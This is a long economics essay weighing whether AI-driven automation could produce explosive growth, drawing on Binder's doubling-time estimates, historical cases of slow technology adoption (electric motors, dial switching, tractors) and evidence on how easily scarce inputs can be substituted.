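The machines in the one-good example have a payback time of two years, so they can't grow by more than 50 percent a year. In an economy that ran on today's solar panels instead of fossil fuels, electricity generation would have the longest payback time, at about 1.6 years. Much of the material in a panel protects it from the weather so that it lasts for decades, but an industry that doubled every few months would gain little from a 25-year lifespan.

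Binder's alternative is a plastic film with very thin solar cells inside, which robots would unroll across the ground and replace after a year. Batteries made largely from iron ore would store power overnight. Including transmission lines, storage and the factories to build everything, the system could double in ten days to a month. The design exists only on paper, and it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder also warns that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar film and might limit the economy to slower growth.

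At such speeds, the Earth soon becomes a constraint. Binder's estimates for solar power range from 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, to 6,000 terawatts if panels covered all land. That is an increase of about 330 times, or between eight and nine doublings. An industry that doubled every year would run out of land in less than a decade, and one that doubled every month would run out in less than a year. Other energy sources could raise this limit, but very fast growth on one planet can't last long.

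### Where the loop could break

These estimates depend most on machines doing every task the core requires. Holden Karnofsky, who initiated the project behind Binder's series, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* that rapid growth needs extreme levels of automation. People could keep some tasks, but the set would have to be small and limited.

Repair and installation, which together make up about 6 percent of the work in Binder's machine economy, would probably be the hardest tasks to automate. Breakdowns are irregular, and a technician often has to reach behind a panel and find a connector by touch, which current robot grippers do badly. Feeding flexible cables into place is another unsolved problem. Binder guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, it would fail at a few percent of tasks. New factories could avoid many of these tasks by using modules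 that a robot can pull out and replace. But Binder did not check each construction task to see whether existing machines can do it, so the estimate is partly a judgement about what engineers would manage if they tried.

Binder replies that a few remaining tasks would matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move over to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The weak-link model gives the same figure when the elasticity is zero. Binder thinks engineers could automate the last tasks during that growth, but someone who thinks those tasks will always need people would expect little growth beyond it. The figure also depends on people retraining quickly, perhaps with an AI guiding them through the job.

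Chips could be a harder problem. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought it quite possible that advanced chip production, which is complex and slow to expand, would limit growth after a few doublings. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the physical capital the economy needs, and that builders can make up for long delays by starting more factories. That answer holds if builders can buy what the factories need. But as the table of bought chips shows, a cheap part can limit growth as much as an expensive one.

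The input-output method can't settle this because it assumes the self-sufficiency that critics doubt. It models a closed economy, so an imported chip-making machine counts as something American machine-builders could produce with their usual methods. Binder also acknowledged that a broader industry could contain a hidden bottleneck, and that computing costs a thousand times higher than assumed would be a strong drag, though probably not for long. A convincing answer would need a list of the machines and materials used to make a chip, and an estimate of how long it would take to make each one somewhere else.

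Minerals look like less of an obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, according to Binder, so poor ores could become far more expensive to process without slowing growth much. Iron and aluminium are abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is the exception, because building four times today's capital with current methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to today's solar or nuclear technology would lengthen the doubling time from about eleven months to around a year and a half, before counting construction delays.

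Even where land and minerals are plentiful, governments or owners can restrict access to them. Binder's faster estimates assume no regulatory delay. A two-year wait for each building would by itself slow the first part's estimate to a doubling about every year and a half, which is still very fast, but a government can also refuse to allow a mine or a power line. Binder expects some state to allow the robots, because it would soon be far richer than one that banned them. This is plausible for factories, which can go almost anywhere, but a rich copper deposit or a port can't be moved, and whoever controls it can ask for a share of the profits or refuse access.

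Rapid growth also depends on the owners reinvesting. People in rich countries consume about four-fifths of what they produce, whereas the fastest growth estimates are based on reinvesting everything. But Binder estimates that an automated economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output, as would the supply of goods left over for people.

Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want all this output, since nobody buys a car every other day. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand would therefore hold up for a while, but a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. After that, growth would depend on people wanting things they can't buy now, or on governments wanting weapons and influence.

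Rivalry could provide that motive. If two equal countries could each grow at Binder's maximum rate, and one reinvested everything while the other consumed half, the first would have about twice the output after two years. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, includes the argument that competition makes restraint unstable for this reason. In another Forethought conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage, even if a democracy developed the AI first. Such governments could hold consumption down for longer. In Binder's model of the transition, the fastest path keeps living standards at today's level while the share of output going into new machines passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth.

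## How long linked technologies delayed change in the past

Nobody can yet check forecasts about robots that build robots, but history provides a partial check on the opposing claim, that links between technologies hold new ones back. Many good inventions took decades to spread. It is much harder to show that these links caused the delay, because people also put off buying things that are expensive, unreliable or not much better than what they already have.

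### Britain's coal wagons

One of the oldest examples is the small wagon in which British railways carried coal. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these "silly little bobtailed carriages" and took them as a sign that Britain was stuck with outdated equipment. Marvin Frankel in 1955 and Charles Kindleberger in 1961 used the same wagons to illustrate technical interrelatedness. Larger wagons would have needed different sidings and loading gear, which often belonged to someone else. The railways owned the main lines, but collieries and coal merchants owned many of the wagons.

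A made-up example shows how divided ownership can delay a worthwhile change. Larger wagons would save the railway £100,000 a year, but they would cost the collieries £40,000 a year and the merchants £30,000 a year for new sidings and loading gear. A single owner of the whole system would make the change and gain £30,000 a year. With separate owners, the railway would have to pay the others at least £70,000 a year and agree on the shares with hundreds of firms, any of which could hold out for more.

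Va Nee Van Vleck thought this story left out part of the cost. In *Reassessing Technological Backwardness* (1995), a summary of her doctoral thesis, she denied that the wagons were backward. In *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain* (1997), she looked at the full cost of getting coal to the customer, including the last stretch by road. She conceded that small wagons may have made the rail journey more expensive, but they reduced the need for costly road delivery. If larger wagons had added £40,000 a year to road delivery costs in the example, even a single owner would have lost £10,000 by switching.

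Peter Scott (1998), in *Technical and Institutional Interrelatedness in British Rail Coal Haulage*, argued that Van Vleck had considerably underestimated the cost of the rail distribution system, and that small, privately owned wagons wasted resources instead of saving them. In the example, this would mean that the railway's potential saving was well above £100,000.

Both sides accept that wagons, sidings and local coal yards had to fit together, but they disagree about whether a better combination was available. The persistence of small wagons can't settle this, because they would have stayed in use whether they were a sensible choice or an inferior one that was hard to abandon. The answer may also have changed over time. Van Vleck's defence depends on road delivery being expensive, so it would have weakened as lorries replaced horses, and Scott's study covers the period up to the Second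 World War. The wagons are therefore doubtful evidence that linked technologies delayed change.

### Electric motors in old factories

Electric motors were slow to take over American factories, and Paul David's "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) made this the best-known example of a delayed technology. David wanted to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity, and he saw a precedent in the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Divided ownership can't explain the delay in factories, because a factory owner usually controlled the engine, the building and the machines.

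History News Network reports that light bulbs were available by 1879 and that New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet at the turn of the century, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts electricity's share of that power at 25 percent in 1909. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and its share was 78 percent by 1929.

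Devine describes the system that motors had to replace. A large steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts that ran along the ceiling for the length of the building. Leather belts connected these shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows underneath. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and when a shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

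The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in its basement beside the steam engines they replaced and connected them to the existing shafts. One of the motors drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

Owners then tried giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1 percent of the total.

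The large gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without the shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could travel anywhere in the building, and the roof could be lighter because it no longer had to carry tons of steel. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures came from manufacturers' own estimates and may be too high, but even half that gain would have been far more than the saving on coal.

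Unit drive needed motors with five to seven times as much total capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. A shared motor could be smaller than those motors combined, since its machines did not all work hard at once. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine ran on ceiling shafts until 1962.

Productivity followed a similar timetable. David and Wright, in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, found that for about three decades before 1919, output in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the capital and labour that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Growth of 1 percent for thirty years adds about 35 percent, while growth of 5 percent for ten years adds 63 percent. A long pause followed by a jump is what the productivity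 J-curve would lead one to expect, though other things changed in the 1920s too, including the spread of assembly lines. (These owed something to the freedom to put machines anywhere.)

The need to rearrange factories explains fairly well why the benefits of electric motors came late, but it is a weaker explanation of why factories were slow to adopt the motors. Before 1885, few motors could produce even one horsepower. In the early 1890s, large factories could still run their machines more cheaply on steam, and electric utilities often couldn't supply enough power at any price. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, likewise concludes that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established. An owner who waited until 1900 may simply have been waiting for a better and cheaper product.

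### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators in 1978, on an island off California with about 2,000 inhabitants.

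Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, examine why AT&T took so long to automate its operators' work. The company seems ideally placed to have done so. It had plenty of capital, knew the technology well, and made its own equipment, so it didn't depend on outside suppliers. It also had a strong motive, since by the 1920s it was the country's largest employer and more than half of its workers were operators. Their work became harder as the network grew, because the number of possible connections rises roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, exceeding a billion in a city with 45,000 telephones.

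Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay largely to the work operators did besides connecting calls. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets the company used for billing, helped callers who didn't know a number, and handled emergencies. Callers in big cities also asked for a number by giving the operator an exchange name and four digits. To let them dial the name themselves, AT&T put letters next to the digits on the dial, so that callers could spell out the start of it. The company also had to rewire exchanges, issue new telephones and directories, and teach the public to dial, which some customers resented. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

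Their model has one task, such as switching, that every other activity depends on. Automating that task alone can lose money, as with the clothing firm whose AI chose items the warehouse didn't have ready. Converting everything means buying new equipment for every activity, which may not be worthwhile until the equipment improves or the market grows.

Feigenbaum and Gross used more than 26,000 newspaper pages and company records to identify 688 American cities where dial service had begun by April 1940. They used census records to compare telephone workers before and after the change with those in cities that had not yet switched. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half, and total employment in the industry fell by about 30 percent. The companies employed more clerks and mechanics, and electrical engineers replaced some electricians. This is good evidence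 that automating one task changed work throughout the company, but not direct evidence that the need for those changes delayed automation, because a company could make many changes quickly.

Feigenbaum and Gross rely mainly on AT&T's records to explain the early delay, but those records also contain another explanation. Tests in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment brought no real savings and no better service than operators did. AT&T kept testing almost continuously from 1907 but didn't begin to recommend the machines until 1917, at first just for large cities. Smaller, independent companies had used them much sooner, including in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. In 1904 AT&T's engineers were already inspecting the independents' automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and elsewhere. The independents' earlier adoption fits the idea that AT&T was slow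 because it had built so much around its operators. It also suggests that the delay was partly due to AT&T itself rather than the technology.

The sixty years after 1919 have a different explanation, which Feigenbaum and Gross set out in the second half of their paper. Let Q be the number of subscribers, c the cost of serving each possible connection by hand, c′ the cost by machine, and F the fixed cost of installing the machine. Automation pays when:

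(c − c′) × Q²/2 > F

If savings from dial equipment grow with the square of the number of subscribers, a town with a tenth as many subscribers as a city saves only about a hundredth as much, so the equipment might have to become a hundred times cheaper before the town should buy it. Savings probably grow more slowly than that, since people don't call everyone they could, but the order in which cities switched fits the general idea. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next fifty, 31 percent of cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest.

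Interdependence therefore explains at most part of the first thirty of the ninety years. Most of the later delay was in small towns where a machine wasn't worth the money. Electric motors in factories followed a similar timetable once they had begun to spread.

| | Electric motors in US factories | Dial switching at AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| Invention or first use | 1883 | 1889 |
| Start of the spread | under 5% in 1899 | first exchange in 1919 |
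| About ten years later | 25% in 1909 | 32% by 1930 |
| About twenty years later | about half in 1920 | 60% by 1940 |
| Last known users of the old method | at least 1962 | 1978 |

In both cases, the new technology took about twenty years to go from almost nothing to at least half the market. The last users took decades longer to switch, but most of the economic effect came before they did.

Telephone companies elsewhere automated no faster. Britain and Australia both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, and Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. Both systems were state-owned, so American regulation can't fully explain the delay. But none of the three countries had much competition in telephones, so comparing them can't show whether competition would have sped up automation. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect it would not have, because each company would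 have had fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of the machines.

### Tractors and cheap farmhands

American farmers were also slow to replace horses with tractors. In 1920 they kept more than 26 million horses and mules. Most of the switch came after 1940, although the price of an average tractor had fallen sharply between 1910 and 1920 and changed much less afterwards. Historians had blamed the slow uptake in the 1920s on shortages of credit, farms that were too small and the organisation of tenant plantations. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who had a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

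Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, showed that none of these obstacles is necessary to explain the delay. In their model, farmers rent whatever mixture of tractors, horses, land and labour is most profitable that year, and never have to learn anything, borrow money or reorganise. Using actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model produced an S-shaped adoption curve close to the real one.

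One of the two things that held tractors back in the model was the poor quality of early machines. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that average quality more than doubled between 1919 and 1955, using data on the characteristics and prices of almost every model sold in those years. A tractor in 1950 cost about as much as one in 1920 but did far more.

The other reason was wages. Farming with horses takes a lot of labour, which didn't matter much while labour was cheap. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half in the early 1930s, then doubled in the 1940s, which made horses an expensive way to farm. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, their model had about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s, and the shortfall was much larger when they held tractor quality at its 1910 level.

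The elasticity of substitution between tractor and horse work is estimated at about 5.5, which means the two were close substitutes and modest changes in their relative cost could cause a large switch. A model of tractor adoption that used an elasticity of one greatly underpredicted the spread of tractors.

The model fits the data impressively well, partly because of how it was built. Manuelli and Seshadri chose several of its parameters to match the ratios of tractors and horses to farm output in 1910 and 1960. They also adjusted farm productivity each year to reproduce actual output. The real test is therefore how well the model matches the path of those ratios between the two dates and other things it wasn't designed to match, such as farm employment, where its correlation with the data is 0.73.

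The model also takes the slow improvement of tractors as given. Interdependence could have slowed that improvement in the factories and design offices, even if it had no effect on the farm. Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that early tractors spread quickly in the few jobs they could do, and more widely only once manufacturers had made them versatile enough for other kinds of farm work.

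Wages also link a technology to the rest of the economy, but differently from the way a siding limits a wagon. A tractor could work without anyone else changing, but it became more worthwhile when other industries offered farmhands better pay. Rising wages could also make a robot more worthwhile, and if it cost only slightly more than a worker, a small fall in its price could end a long delay. In their conclusion, Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that similar forces explain the late spread of diesel locomotives, which American railways adopted mainly in the 1940s and 1950s although the first dated from 1924. They did not model this example.

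### Adoption lags across countries

Because any single case may be unusual, economists have also compared many technologies at once. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) examined 15 technologies, from railways and telephones to computers, in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimated each country's adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption there.

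Records of when a technology first arrived are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the lag from the shape of later growth. In their model, use of a technology grows very quickly at first, because each new version adds a lot when there are few others. Growth then slows towards a steady rate. The more sharply a country's growth curve still bends, the more recently the country must have adopted the technology. The method gave plausible and precise estimates for about two thirds of the country-technology pairs.

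On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 percent. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention, and that this held throughout the two centuries, so the acceleration began long before the internet or modern globalisation.

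*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with data up to 2023 for the newest ones. The average lag was 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractor | 1892 | 65 |
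| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 |

Across all the technologies, the lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each later year of invention, so it halves roughly every sixty years. Extending the trend slightly gives a typical lag of about eight years for something invented in 2020.

The trend is real, but the latest figures probably exaggerate it. A country that adopts a 2009 invention in 2040 can't appear in data that end in 2023, so the slowest adopters are missing. The lags also depend on the choice of invention date. The lag for electric cars is counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype that few people would have wanted to buy, while the lag for 4G is counted from a finished commercial service. 4G was also an upgrade to existing mobile networks, and its two-year lag measures when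 people came within range of a signal, whether or not they used it. Solar power needed much cheaper panels as well as changes to the grid, and either could explain its 56-year lag.

An adoption lag also measures only how soon a technology is first used in a country, not how fast it then spreads. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual use. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn took between 4 and 12, depending on the state. There are signs that this stage has become faster too. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries lagging in the use of a technology caught up three times as fast if it dated from after 1925. But catching up is easier than leading, because followers can copy working practices that others have already developed.

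### From dynamos to AI

The famous cases are a poor sample of technologies in general. David was looking for a precedent for computers' disappointing results, and Feigenbaum and Gross wanted to explain a ninety-year delay. Few historians write about why a technology spread quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross do mention some fast cases. Vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century, and doctors didn't have to change much about how they practised. Hybrid corn didn't require a new way of farming either. Wartime production also provides fast cases.

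These exceptions support the idea that interdependence causes delay, because the fast technologies were mostly ones that fitted into existing work. But the examples are hand-picked. A fair test would start with a list of inventions chosen without regard to how quickly they spread, count how many other things had to change for each one, and check whether that number predicted the delay after allowing for price and quality. The cross-country data come closest to such a list. They show that lags depend heavily on the technology, but not which feature of it matters.

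Even a complete list of widely used technologies would leave out inventions that failed because they never found the equipment or customers they needed. Omitting them makes interdependence look less important than it was. Historians' preference for slow cases has the opposite effect, and there is no obvious way to tell which bias is larger. Most of the 265 innovations took 15 to 30 years, which is a better starting point than AT&T's 90 years. But that range applies only to technologies that succeeded, and it includes every cause of delay, not just interdependence.

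In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David defended the comparison with electricity against sceptics who thought that electrification and computerisation had little in common. But people had to do all the redesign that electric motors and Strowger's switch required, whereas AI might do some of the redesign it requires, as some of Narayanan and Kapoor's critics argue.

AT&T's list of obstacles gives an idea of how much AI might help. Devising the letters on the dial, writing instructions for the exchanges and changing the accounts were desk work, which a capable AI might have finished in weeks. Making millions of telephones and rewiring thousands of exchanges were physical work, which would have needed robots or a great many electricians. Teaching the public to dial and getting regulators to approve new prices took other people's time. Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate how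 many years of delay each obstacle caused. AI would have removed most of the early delay if the desk work was the slowest part, but much less if the field trials were.

AI software is also less likely to reach small customers long after large ones. AT&T had to install a machine in every town, so it paid the fixed cost again each time. A company that has developed an AI bookkeeper can offer it to a village shop for little more than the cost of running it. A robot that stocks shelves is more like a telephone exchange, because someone has to buy one for each shop.

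Growth can shorten delays that come from old buildings. If factory capacity grows by 5 percent a year and owners never rebuild their existing plants, half of all capacity will be in new plants after about fourteen years. If capacity doubles every year, as in some forecasts for automated industry, this takes one year. It would then hardly matter if the old plants kept their ceiling shafts. But growth shortens the delay this much only once it is fast. The first new factories would still have to get their machines, power and permits from an economy growing at the usual 2 or 3 percent.

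## Whether production can work around a scarce input

American factories could keep running on steam while their owners waited to rebuild around electric motors. A shortage does more harm when the old method stops working and nobody has a new one. The amount of harm depends on the elasticity of substitution, which economists have tried to measure by studying firms that suddenly lost a supplier.

### The 2011 earthquake

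On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. The country's manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month and didn't return to its trend until July. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, traced the effects on the American operations of Japanese companies. Inputs from Japan made up about 22 percent of these firms' costs, compared with 1 percent for other firms.

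Boehm and colleagues used US Census Bureau records that link each import and export to a firm. They compared the Japanese-owned firms with other multinationals, weighted to resemble them in size and industry. Most individual firms had no monthly output figures, so the researchers used exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in, which they checked against the car industry's published monthly figures. Two months after the earthquake, these exports were 53 percent below their earlier level, and production at Japanese-owned car plants was 59 percent below.

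Output fell almost exactly in proportion to imported parts. If a firm loses a third of its parts and makes a third fewer cars, its remaining parts, workers and machines have not made up for any of the loss, so the elasticity must be close to zero. (A firm that could instantly cut its workforce and its other purchases might also shrink in proportion, even if the parts were easy to replace. But these firms kept most of their workers.)

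A more detailed calculation gave an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's workers and equipment. For other firms that bought from Japan, the elasticity among materials was between 0.4 and 0.6. The Japanese-owned firms probably had less choice because they bought mostly specialised parts from their own parent companies.

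These figures come from a shortage that everyone expected to end. Imports were back to their trend by October. A manager whose usual supplier will return in a few months has little reason to redesign the product, so the study may reflect firms' decisions to wait more than their ability to work around the shortage if they had to.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the same earthquake's effects within Japan. Their data listed the suppliers and customers of about half of the country's firms, including nearly all those with more than five employees. In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms that bought from the disaster area, 2.8 points lower at those firms' customers, and 3.1 points lower at firms that sold to the disaster area.

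The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster cut national growth by 0.47 percentage points, and that it would have cut growth by 0.21 points without the links between firms inside and outside the area. The links therefore more than doubled the damage, but the total was still about half a percent of GDP.

Carvalho and colleagues also found more room for substitution than Boehm and colleagues had. Over a year, the elasticity was about 0.6 between materials and a firm's workers and equipment, and 1.18 among materials. The data didn't include how much each pair of firms traded or how much equipment each firm had lost, so they filled the gaps with industry averages and government estimates of the destruction. Across the range of those estimates, the first elasticity varies between 0.4 and 0.7, and the second barely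 changes.

### How a small input can hold back a large economy

The economists Baqaee and Farhi corrected Hulten's theorem for large changes and showed that losing a minor input can do major damage if nothing can replace it. Under the uncorrected theorem, a country that spends 1 percent of its income on gas and loses a fifth of its supply would lose only 0.2 percent of its income.

Their correction uses the input's cost share after the shortage as well as before it. If buyers can't do without gas, they bid up its price, and the share of income that goes on gas jumps. The jump reflects every difficulty along the supply chain, so nobody has to trace them one by one. The corrected formula is:

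loss ≈ (old cost share + ½ × rise in cost share) × cut in supply

Suppose gas imports fall by 30 percent and gas rises from 1.2 to 4.8 percent of spending. This formula measures changes in logarithms, so the 30 percent fall counts as 36 percent. At the old share, the loss would be 0.4 percent. The rise in the share adds another 0.6 percentage points, for a total of about 1 percent.

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) shows how strongly the damage depends on the elasticity of substitution. Its example is a simple economy that spends 1 percent of its income on gas and loses 20 percent of its gas supply. The same production function gives the results of larger imbalances.

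| Elasticity between gas and everything else | Output lost if gas falls by 20% | Output lost if gas falls by half | Output if everything except gas grows tenfold (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 18% | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 9.8 |

Moll and colleagues emphasise that the loss drops from 20 percent to 2.7 percent if production is even slightly flexible. With an elasticity of zero, a fifth of the country's workers and machines stand idle for lack of gas, however little the gas used to cost.

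The last column, the relevant one for rapid growth, is much less encouraging. With an elasticity of 0.05, an economy that made ten times as much of everything else would raise its output by only about a quarter. The flexibility that gets a country through a bad winter is therefore far from enough for explosive growth if one input can't expand. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same economy's output would grow sixfold. The prospects for rapid growth thus depend heavily on whether the elasticity is very low or just low, and on whether it stays the same during the years that a tenfold expansion would take.

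### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's experience in 2022 tested the optimistic view that production can work around a scarce input. The country had been getting about 55 percent of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by sea. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, Germans argued about what would happen if the gas stopped. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical company, asked whether the country knowingly wanted to destroy its entire economy.

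Moll and colleagues had a stake in the argument because in March 2022 they and other economists had forecast that a complete stop to Russian gas would reduce output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6 to 12 percent. On television, Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work". The government kept buying Russian gas, but Russia cut deliveries in June and shut the main pipeline at the end of August.

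Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used about 20 percent less gas than in earlier years. Industry used 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. The economy still grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive goods fell by up to 20 percent, but the industries that used those goods carried on almost as before.

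Some factories switched fuels, as glassmakers did by running melting furnaces on oil instead of gas. Others stopped making gas-intensive products such as ammonia and imported them instead, which amounts to importing the gas in another form. Traders also replaced much of the Russian gas, partly with gas imported through terminals in the Netherlands.

A country can work around a gas shortage even if a particular furnace can't run without gas, because it can use different furnaces, make different products or buy from somewhere else. As Moll and colleagues point out, the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms with no flexibility can add up to an economy with an elasticity of one. This helps reconcile the findings from Germany and the earthquake. Japanese-owned factories in America could hardly replace their missing parts, yet Japan as a whole lost only about half a percent of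 GDP.

Nobody knows exactly how much the loss of gas cost Germany, because nobody knows how its economy would have done with the gas. The result can't confirm a forecast loss of 1 to 3 percent of GDP, but it rules out 12 percent, since Germany would have needed a boom of about that size to offset the loss. GDP also leaves out what people lose by paying more for imports. German real wages fell further in 2022 than in any year since at least 1950, though gas was only one of the reasons.

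The German example is too optimistic a guide to a worldwide scarcity, because Germany could buy gas and ammonia from countries that had some to spare. If the whole world runs short of advanced chips or skilled electricians, it can't import more. It has to train people, build factories or redesign the work, all of which take longer than redirecting a shipment.

### From months to years

Elasticities usually rise with time, a pattern economists call the Le Chatelier principle, after a similar one in chemistry. Carvalho and colleagues compare their own estimate with others over different periods, including Peter and Ruane's for Indian factories.

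| Firms | Time to adjust | Elasticity among materials |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that bought from Japan | months | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Japanese firms | one year | 1.2 |
| Indian factories | seven years | 4.7 to 8 |

The studies cover different countries and define materials differently, so their estimates don't form a single curve. But the estimates differ greatly, and in the expected direction. If they are even roughly right, a shortage of one material could halt growth for months and slow it for a few years, but not limit it permanently. This is less reassuring if the rest of the economy is doubling every year, because it would then grow 128-fold in seven years.

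### Machines in place of workers

In the weak-link forecasts, however, the scarce input is human labour, so the relevant evidence is on how easily capital replaces it.

Jones and Tonetti cite several estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, all below one. A 2025 study by the economist Alwyn Young puts it at about 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many earlier studies, argue for an average of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, at the low end of this range, because they regard these estimates as an upper limit.

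The elasticity of substitution between tasks must be lower than the measured elasticity between capital and labour, because the measured figure also reflects machines replacing workers within a task. If ovens become cheaper, for example, a restaurant owner may buy a better one but will still need a cook, as well as people to wash dishes and serve tables. If dishwashing machines become cheap enough, the owner can replace the person at the sink. Statistics on capital and labour combine these two responses, and the second makes capital look like a good substitute for labour even if cooking and washing up are not substitutes at all.

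For the same reason, estimates from past decades may not hold in future. They depend on which machines people could buy at the time. Once a robot can cook, wash up and serve, a restaurant can expand with capital alone. Diners will still want clean plates as well as food, so the elasticity between tasks may be as low as before, but this no longer limits the restaurant because the owner can buy more of every task. An estimate of 0.4 from a time when restaurants could buy ovens but not such robots is therefore very weak evidence of how easily the robots could replace people.

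Jones and Tonetti also report that the share of US business income going to computing equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computers had become vastly more powerful and had spread almost everywhere. The fall fits an elasticity below one, but the earlier rise shows that new uses can outweigh falling prices for a while. The figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

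### Objections to the weak-link forecasts

In March 2026 Coey responded to the draft in which Jones and Tonetti forecast that faster automation would raise output by only 4 percent by 2040. He complained that there was nothing particularly "AI" about the model and suggested several changes, some of which have much larger effects than others.

One objection concerns where research effort goes. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage, and nobody can aim research at a bottleneck. Coey expects strong incentives to do that. Suppose two tasks each start with half of all costs, the elasticity is one half, and machines have already made the first task a hundred times more plentiful. Doubling the first task again would raise output by 0.5 percent, while doubling the second would raise it by 98 percent, so an inventor would work on the second. But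 inventors had similar incentives in the past, and the automation rate that Jones and Tonetti measured already includes the results. The objection therefore holds only if the incentives become much stronger or research responds to them better. Both could happen as the remaining bottlenecks get more expensive.

Coey also suggests that AI could make new ideas easier to find by helping scientists search and combine earlier work. The model has a number for this, φ, which is lower the harder each new idea is to find after the last one. Jones and Tonetti set it at −2, which makes their measure of feedback, Φ, 0.95 when history continues, just below the level at which growth explodes. Raising φ to −1.5 would increase Φ to 1.14, so growth would eventually explode. They give a rough formula for how long that takes:

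years until the explosion ≈ 1 / ((Φ − 1) × today's growth rate)

With growth of 2 percent, the wait is about 360 years. If φ rose to zero, Φ would be 2.85 and the wait would be only 27 years. (The formula probably underestimates the wait. For the fast scenario based on the computer industry, it gives 23 years, while the full simulation takes about 40.) A modest improvement in research therefore completely changes the model's distant future but has little effect on this century, so Coey's argument requires a large improvement.

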